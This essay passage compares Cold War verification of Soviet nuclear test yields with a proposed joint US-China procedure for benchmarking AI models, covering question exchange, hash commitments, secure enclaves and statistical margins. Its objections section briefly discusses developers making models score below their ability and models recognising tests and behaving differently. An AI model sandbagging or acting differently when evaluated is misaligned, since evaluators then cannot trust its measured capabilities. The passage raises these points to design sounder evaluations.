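American officials sometimes treated uncertainty as evidence of cheating. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test with an estimated yield of 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine answer that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of registering at 150 or below, and about the same chance of registering above 600, so a government planning to cheat couldn't count on a low estimate.

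Suspicion also arose because the largest explosions at Semipalatinsk became markedly bigger about two years after the limit took effect. The Soviet Union may have started to exceed the limit, or it may have moved its larger tests there from its Arctic site.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Private American scientists got close to the Soviet test site before their government did. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install three seismic stations near Semipalatinsk and three near the Nevada test site. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, by Berger, Brune and colleagues, who took part, reports that researchers from three American universities set up the first station near Semipalatinsk on 9 July.

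At first the stations had no Soviet nuclear tests to record, because the Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and did not resume until February 1987. During the pause, a leading Soviet scientist told reporters that the project was meant to convince sceptics that seismometers inside the country could verify a test ban (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

In September 1987 the two teams set off three chemical explosions of known size. Khalturin and colleagues list two charges of 9 tons, with magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1, and one of 20 tons, with a magnitude of 2.7. The largest charge gave the weakest signal because it blew out of the ground. To calibrate a seismometer, scientists therefore have to know both the size of an explosion and how well it passed its energy into the rock.

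These stations could not settle the argument about large nuclear tests, but they made it harder to claim that the Soviet Union would never allow foreign instruments on its territory. In 1987, members of Congress proposed 12 official stations. The White House rejected the idea while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from inside the Soviet Union.

### Two explosions, measured by both sides

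The Reagan administration wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. How quickly the cable shortens shows how fast the shock wave is expanding, and larger bombs produce faster shock waves.

CORRTEX also infers the yield from how the surrounding rock moves, although officials described it as a direct measurement. For a bomb near the limit, a one-metre error in the distance between the bomb and the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismometers could be equally accurate once the Soviet site was calibrated.

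Soviet and American weapons scientists met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats with this problem. Their meeting led to the Joint Verification Experiment, which the two governments agreed to in May 1988. Both countries took on-site measurements of two explosions, one in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

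The Nevada explosion, on 17 August 1988, embarrassed the United States. Van der Vink and Paine cite press reports that CORRTEX measured it at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. Distant Soviet seismometers measured it at 140, which was the planned yield according to the Soviet news agency TASS. American officials said that the test was below the limit and that neither side had a problem with it. They were probably right, since 163 is well within a factor of 1.3 of 140. But the Soviet Union could have defended its own tests in the same way for years.

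The Soviet explosion followed on 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated its yield at 113 kilotons from body waves and surface waves. They used calibration curves from before the test, so they hadn't adjusted their method to fit the result. Based on the two formulas above, someone using the Nevada formula without a correction would estimate an explosion of that size at Semipalatinsk to be about 360 kilotons.

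The Senate consented to the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation dates its ratification to 11 December that year.

### What stayed secret and what stayed in dispute

Each side let the other's scientists bring equipment to a test site that had been closed to them, and showed them one test in detail. The Soviet Union also gave the United States the yields of five past tests. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many more. A seismic station in Norway had usable readings from four of these explosions, and the yields estimated from those readings were within 30% of the published ones.

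Neither country had to reveal how its weapons worked. The administration favored CORRTEX partly because it could measure a bomb's yield without exposing other sensitive information about the device.

The public learned less than the two governments did. The United States refused to release the yields of the Soviet joint test and the five past tests, although a Soviet deputy foreign minister had reportedly said that his side was willing to. According to an Energy Department schedule at the National Archives, the experiment's records include both classified and unclassified material and will not be transferred to the archives until 30 years after the treaty ends.

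The United States never fully withdrew its accusation. In 1990 it stopped reporting "likely" violations and said instead that "past evidence suggested" that several tests had exceeded the limit. Later evidence favours the seismologists who disagreed. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020), a conference presentation, found that a new formula for Semipalatinsk fits the yields that Russia announced in the early 1990s very well.

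People also disagree about why the dispute lasted so long. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations used doubts about measurement to delay a complete ban on testing. Paine was involved in the dispute himself, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which wanted such a ban. But a former Reagan defence official wrote in 1988 that some colleagues valued CORRTEX because it would be useless for monitoring a complete ban. In *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (2018), the Russian geophysicists Amramina and Pilipenko also say that the unreliability of monitoring was partly a pretext for delay.

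The timing supports them to some extent. Evernden and a colleague had demonstrated the bias in the early 1970s, but the accusations continued until 1990. Better evidence was available long before the governments settled the matter, and they acted on it only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and relations generally improved. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the experiment's main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists, more than any progress in measurement.

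The settlement also did not end every dispute about testing. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) quotes a State Department finding from 2020 that Russia had conducted experiments with a nuclear yield, though the department did not know how many. This dispute is about whether very small explosions happened at all, so a better formula for large ones would not help settle it.

### What carries over to AI

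The Joint Verification Experiment worked partly because both teams measured the same explosion, so any difference in their results had to come from their methods. Open-weight AI models are even better suited to this kind of comparison, because American and Chinese laboratories can run identical weights repeatedly, whereas an explosion can't be repeated. CAISI already does something similar when it reproduces a developer's published score before running its own tests. The closed American models can't be shared in this way.

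It also helped that both sides took measurements. The Nevada result was convincing because American equipment made an American bomb look too large, which nobody could suspect the Americans of wanting. SuperCLUE's rankings come from a Chinese group and put American models first, so they are persuasive for the same reason.

The most useful precedent may be the way seismologists dealt with bias. They attributed it to hot rock under Nevada, an explanation that anyone could test. If it was right, surface waves should differ much less between the sites, and an American bomb in Alaska should look too large as well. Both predictions were correct. The complaint that American tests favour American models is too vague to correct for. The effect of Z.ai's prompt template on GLM-5.2's mathematics scores is a much closer parallel, because another laboratory can repeat the test and measure the effect.

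### Where the comparison fails

An underground explosion has a single yield, which radiochemical analysis can measure to within about 10%. Scientists used that measurement as the standard for judging seismometers and CORRTEX. AI evaluators have no such standard. A benchmark score, like a seismic magnitude, has to be interpreted, but there is no agreed underlying quantity that a better instrument could measure. The two indexes that disagree about Kimi K3's lag may each accurately summarize different skills.

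The rock under Semipalatinsk also stays the same, so once scientists had calibrated the site, they could correct their estimates of past and future tests there. But a correction for one AI model may be useless for the next, and companies release new models every few weeks. Even two American models of the same generation may need opposite corrections, as results on the translated BrainBench puzzles suggested.

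The treaty made the nuclear question easier by setting a limit. Scientists didn't have to agree whether a test was 113 or 120 kilotons, because both were under the limit, and the Nixon and Ford administrations had considered accuracy within a factor of two good enough. Nobody has set a similar limit for the American lead in AI, so anyone who wants to can treat a disagreement of two or three months as important.

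Cheating on AI tests also differs from cheating on a nuclear test limit. A country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which could make the signal up to 70 times weaker at low frequencies. The Office of Technology Assessment did not consider this feasible for explosions above 10 kilotons, so this method could not hide a violation of the 150-kiloton limit. But AI developers can train models on material that resembles a test, which can raise the scores of the strongest models as well as the weakest.

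The comparison holds best for narrow claims. If the weights, tasks, prompt, tools and budget are all fixed, the share of tasks a model solves has a true value that scientists in both countries could estimate by repeated runs. A claim that China is eight months behind in AI is broader, more like a claim about which country had the better nuclear arsenal. Accurate measurements of yield could have informed the argument about arsenals, but people would still have disagreed about how much yield mattered compared with the accuracy or number of the missiles.

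## What procedure could scientists from both countries accept?

Scientists from the two countries could estimate even a narrow figure together only if their governments allowed it. The governments at least resumed talks about AI in 2026. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to a new round of safety talks (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Later that month, the two presidents agreed to create a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

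In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. In a television interview afterwards, Trump said that both favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* described promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

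None of these accounts mentions a joint test or a shared benchmark, though the governments may have discussed one privately. Bessent's exchange of best practices comes closest, but the two countries could exchange them without testing the same model.

Scientists also meet unofficially. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together experts mainly from China and Western countries. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is closely involved. The first three meetings produced joint statements about AI risks and the need for cooperation. Such statements are easier to agree on than a model's score.

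### Joint tests without China

The best existing template for a joint test comes from NAAIMES, the network of government AI institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was left out at the start. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) suggests that China set up the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) partly to claim a seat.

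According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), CnAISDA describes itself as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. But eight months after its launch it had no staff or budget of its own, according to ZDNet Korea's *中 AI 안전 연구소 출범 8개월…"실질 감독 없이 외교만 앞세워* (2025). It is an alliance of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University, so a Chinese testing team would probably have to come from one of them.

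The network has published three joint exercises. American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, tested whether two open-weight models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore ran all the tests, and Australia and Japan repeated some of them in Mandarin and Japanese to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

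The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one part on fraud and leaks of private information, in nine languages, and another on cyber security. The United States did not take part. Both exercises aimed to improve testing methods, and their reports didn't identify which model got which result. That may have made cooperation easier, but a test comparing the two countries' models would have to name them.

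Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked at what each member did in the three exercises and found no later exercise. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring instruments. A Chinese team that wrote half the questions for an American-run test would be in much the same position. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models, freedom in its analysis and the right to publish, which seem like minimum conditions for two rivals.

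Scientists could run a joint test with Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, which institutions in both countries have already used. The Shanghai AI Laboratory used it in its own risk assessment, ZDNet Korea reported, and CAISI used it to run two of its benchmarks for GLM-5.2.

### Eight steps

A joint test could work like this, with one team of scientists from each country:

1. The teams agree in writing which subjects the test covers and what the result may be used to claim.
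2. Each team privately writes 200 questions.
3. The teams choose the models and record the exact versions.
4. They exchange questions. Each team may strike out up to 50 of the other's, giving a reason each time, and a random draw reduces each set to 150.
5. They publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the 300 questions, the answers, the marking rules and the settings.
6. Each team publishes its predictions.
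7. Each team runs all the models and marks all the answers.
8. They publish one report with the questions, the raw answers and any dissents.

For the first step, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to define exactly what they are measuring and list what they leave out. The two teams might agree to measure "the share of these problems in mathematics, science and programming that each country's best public model solved on 1 March". Both teams could accept that measure, though it is much narrower than "who is ahead in AI".

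The order of steps 2 to 4 limits leaks. Before the models are fixed, each team has seen only its own questions, so it could leak only those to developers at home. Comparing scores on the two halves might then reveal the leak. Neither team should try the questions on a model during the review, because it could then strike out the ones its own country's models get wrong.

Every question should exist in both English and Chinese. Vij and colleagues found literal translation inadequate. For example, leaving an English name in a translated prompt mixes languages in a way no native speaker would. Each team could write questions in its own language and have the other team rewrite them in theirs, with both checking that the answers stay the same.

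Computers should mark any answer that is a number or a program that passes or fails its tests. In the third exercise, AI judges disagreed with human markers on 15% to 41% of the results, depending on the judge and the language. The error would probably be smaller here, because a chemistry answer is easier to judge than whether an agent behaved safely. But the AI judges were stricter than humans in Mandarin and more lenient in most other languages, which could bias a comparison between the two countries. If some answers need judgement, markers from both countries should grade them without knowing which model wrote them.

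NAAIMES says every model should always be scored the same way, but allows different prompts and settings when the aim is to find each model's best performance. The teams could test each model twice, once under common settings and once under those its developer recommends. Comparing the results would show how much of the gap between models depends on how they are prompted and set up.

The cyber part of the third exercise suggests which settings matter enough to negotiate. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. A higher temperature lowered one model's performance but not the other's. Uncertainty about the success rate stopped falling after about five attempts at each task, so five attempts may be enough. Doubling the token limit to 5 million hardly helped, but the models tested were weak by current standards, and today's best ones may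 make better use of the extra tokens.

Predicting the result before the test makes it harder for either team to explain it away later. Suppose the American team predicts a gap of 12 points and the Chinese team predicts 4. If the measured gap is 10 points, plus or minus 5, the result fits the American prediction and not the Chinese one. The Chinese team can still disagree, but it has to explain either what it got wrong or what went wrong in the test.

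Before testing any closed model, the two teams should separately run the same open-weight model and compare their scores. As in the Joint Verification Experiment, both sides would measure the same thing. Suppose that, by chance, the model's answers to 30 of the 300 questions change between right and wrong from one run to the next. The two teams' scores should then usually be within about 4 percentage points of each other. A larger difference would mean one team had set something up differently, and they could find out what it was before it affected a national ranking.

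### Sealing the test in advance

The fingerprint in step 5 is a hash, a short string of characters that a hash function computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters. Its hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and its hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as the first, or to work out a long, unpredictable file from its hash.

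The teams would put the questions, answers and rules in one file, compute its hash and publish the hash before the test. Afterwards they would publish the file. Anyone could then recompute the hash, and if even a comma had changed, it would not match the published one. CAISI could have used a hash to prove that it chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 in advance.

Each team adds a long random string to its prediction before hashing it, and reveals the string later with the prediction. If a team hashed only the words "10 points", its rival could hash the same phrase with every number from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. The random string prevents this, so each team can commit to its forecast without seeing the other's.

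The same trick makes the random draw fair. Each team picks a secret number, adds a random string and publishes the hash. Then both reveal their numbers, and a program uses the sum to select the questions. Neither team can control the draw, because each commits to its number before learning the other's.

A hash shows only that the file hasn't changed. The questions could still be bad, or someone could have shown them to a developer.

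### When the model and the test are both secret

With a closed model, the developer wants to keep the weights secret, and the evaluator may want to keep the questions secret too.

Secure hardware offers one solution. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area of memory, called an enclave, which even the owner of the machine isn't supposed to be able to read. A test would go like this:

1. Both sides inspect a program that loads a model, asks it the questions and releases only the marks.
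2. The chip computes a hash of the program it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The developer checks the signature and sends the encrypted weights to the enclave. The evaluator does the same with the questions.
4. The program runs the test, releases the marks and deletes everything else.

If the enclave releases only a right-or-wrong mark for each of 300 questions, it reveals very little about the model or the test. But both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips with this feature, is American. Someone with physical access to the machine may also be able to break the enclave's protection, so its location matters. A model like Kimi K3 needs about 2.8 terabytes of memory at 8 bits per parameter, and a server with eight 192-gigabyte chips has only about 1.5, so the enclave would have to span at least two servers.

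Cryptography can replace some of that trust. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer publishes a commitment to its weights, much like a hash. For each answer, it produces a proof that those weights gave that answer to that question. The evaluator can check the proof without learning the weights. This would stop the developer from secretly using a different model, but the developer would still see the questions because it has to run the model on them. Hiding the questions as well requires computing on encrypted data, which is even slower than producing these proofs.

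Such proofs take far more computation than the answers. If a proof took 1,000 times as much computation as an answer, proving three of the 300 answers would take ten times as much as the whole test. Spot checks on a few short answers might be feasible, but a proof for a programming task that takes several hours probably wouldn't be.

A first joint test doesn't seem to need enclaves or proofs. The teams plan to publish the questions, so they only need to keep them secret until the models have answered. If a company first sees a question when its model is answering it, the company can't retrain the model in time. Enclaves and proofs matter more for tests that evaluators want to reuse, such as PortBench, or for unreleased models.

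More simply, both teams could work together in a third country, using an ordinary paid account. OpenAI lists Singapore as a supported location, and Singapore's AI institute has already run tests in English and Mandarin. Chinese scientists might not consider Singapore neutral, since it belongs to a network that includes the United States but not China. Anthropic and OpenAI would also have to agree to Chinese scientists being present. The teams could repeat some questions through another customer's account to check that the company wasn't serving them a special model.

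### How many questions are enough?

Suppose the American model solves 180 of the 300 questions (60%) and the Chinese model solves 150 (50%). The gap is 10 percentage points, but a different set of 300 questions would have given a slightly different gap.

The simplest calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

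√(0.6 × 0.4 / 300 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 300) = 0.040

or 4.0 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 8 points, so the gap could be anywhere from 2 to 18.

That wastes information, because both models answered the same questions. The teams can compare them one question at a time:

| | Chinese model right | Chinese model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| American model right | 135 | 45 |
| American model wrong | 15 | 105 |

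Both models solved 135 questions and neither solved 105, which doesn't help to tell them apart. The gap comes from the other 60, of which the American model won 45 and the Chinese model 15. The standard error is now

√(45 + 15 − (45 − 15)² / 300) / 300 = 0.025

or 2.5 points, and the margin falls to about 5. The gap is between 5 and 15 points. With separate questions for each model, the teams would have needed about 770 per model to be this precise.

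If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 45 to 15 would happen by chance about once in 7,000 tests. The teams could therefore be very confident about which model did better on this kind of question, but much less confident about the size of the gap.

Real tests are often too small to support the differences people quote from them. The third network exercise had 156 tasks for each model and language, and Seah and colleagues warn that a 2% difference is only about three tasks. CAISI's standard error for GLM-5.2 on PortBench was 4.5 points, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points. If two models disagree on a fifth of the questions, as in the example, a joint test would need about 850 questions to reduce the margin to 3 points. A test with 300 questions therefore can't reliably detect a 3% gap like the one Bloomberg Intelligence reported in October.

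These margins of error account only for chance in which questions were included in the test. They don't account for bad questions, and they are too small if many questions are variations on the same problem.

### American questions and Chinese questions

The two halves of the test provide a check that neither team could do alone. The 60 questions that only one model solved might divide like this:

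| Written by | Only the American model right | Only the Chinese model right | Gap in points | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans (150 questions) | 26 | 4 | 14.7 | 6.8 |
| Chinese (150 questions) | 19 | 11 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| All 300 | 45 | 15 | 10.0 | 4.9 |

An American newspaper could accurately quote the table as showing a lead of 15 points, and a Chinese one could accurately quote it as showing no significant difference on Chinese questions. But the two gaps differ by only 9.3 points, with a margin of error of 9.8, so chance could explain the whole difference between them.

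The margin of error on the difference between the halves is about twice the margin on the overall gap, because each half has fewer questions and subtracting one uncertain number from another adds uncertainty. The teams would need about 1,200 questions to detect a difference of 5 points between the halves. With 300, they could detect an unfair half only if it was very unfair.

If the difference remains in a larger test, the teams should first compare odds instead of points, in case the difference arose only because one half of the test was easier.

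The scientists could then test whether the gap between the models changes when the same questions are asked in Chinese instead of English. If it does, translation or language ability is the likely cause. Differential item functioning analysis, which is used in school tests, could help find the questions responsible. If the gap depends on who wrote the questions, whatever their language, the writers may have favoured familiar material, or someone may have leaked questions to developers in their own country. New questions on the same topics, written after the models were finalized, would distinguish these explanations, because a leak should help only with the old questions.

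Even then, the results on the two halves alone can't show which side's questions are unfair. The American model could have a bigger lead on the American half because the American questions favour it, or because the Chinese questions favour the Chinese model. Testing a model from a third country, such as one from the French company Mistral, would help. If the American model's lead over Mistral's was also much larger on the American half, while the Chinese model's lead over Mistral's was the same on both, the American questions would be the unfair ones.

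If the cause stays unclear, the report should give both gaps, because averaging them is fair only if the two biases are equal and opposite.

### Objections

A joint report could be out of date by the time it appears. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in five months, and Moonshot released a successor to Kimi K3 even sooner. Scientists could shorten the delay by writing the questions before choosing the models, which would leave only the review, the test and the report for afterwards. Those might take two months. The result would still be somewhat useful after the models were replaced, because readers could compare faster measures against it. If the joint test found a gap of 10 points between two models, readers could see which existing indexes had given the most similar ranking and gap.

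The questions left over from the draw could link one round's results to the next, since no model would have seen them. But each side would have at most 50 left over, and even 100 questions give a margin of error of about 9 points.

Some officials will worry that testing reveals too much. Former American officials told Chow that talks with China help Washington learn about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, so Beijing presumably has reason to be careful. Testing only public models removes most of this concern, because anyone who can buy or download a model can already test it.

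Dangerous skills are harder to test jointly. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes a Canadian proposal for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their methods but withhold sensitive material on weapons and cyber attacks. American and Chinese scientists could hardly write and review exploit tasks together. If they left out cyber security, their measured gap would probably be smaller than CAISI's, because cyber security is one of the subjects where the measured American lead is largest. They would have to explain this in their report.

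A developer might also deliberately make its model score below its ability. Which side would want to do this depends on how the result will be used, which is a good reason to settle that in step 1. If a high Chinese score would lead to tighter American chip controls, a Chinese company could prefer a low one. If testers use downloaded weights, the company would have had to weaken the model for its customers too. A closed model is easier to adjust for a test, so it matters more that testers use ordinary accounts and compare the results with earlier scores.

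A model might behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists deceiving evaluators and concealing capabilities among the risks of AI, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, so this is a shared concern. In the English part of the third network exercise, the two agents together seemed to notice that they were in a simulation in at least seven cases. More realistic tasks reduce the problem, but no procedure can rule it out, so the scores are best understood as the minimum each model can do.

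Legal restrictions could prevent the test. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and in October China proposed controls on exporting some of its largest models. In the simplest version of the procedure, each team runs open-weight models on its own computers, and only questions, answers and marks cross the border. The teams would still need written permission from both governments, especially for the closed models, and scientists at state institutes would be unwise to start without it.

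The hardest objection to answer is that either government may reject a number it dislikes. CAISI (2026) promised to keep advocating both for American interests and for "gold-standard measurement science" in the international network. A Chinese state institute would be under at least as much pressure to promote its country's interests. The Chinese company Fangcun did criticise some of the behaviour of DeepSeek's latest model in a published assessment, but in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, Fangcun's chief executive was careful to say that the problems were common to the industry.

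The teams can make suppression harder by giving each team a complete copy of the raw answers and the right to publish on a fixed date, whatever the other decides. They could also publish a hash of the answers before marking them, so that neither team could alter them unnoticed. A government could still reject the result, but it would have to object to particular questions or settings that its own scientists had approved. University scientists could reduce the risk by starting with a pilot on open-weight models from both countries, which would need no help from Anthropic or OpenAI and would not produce a result about the most advanced models for either government to publicize.
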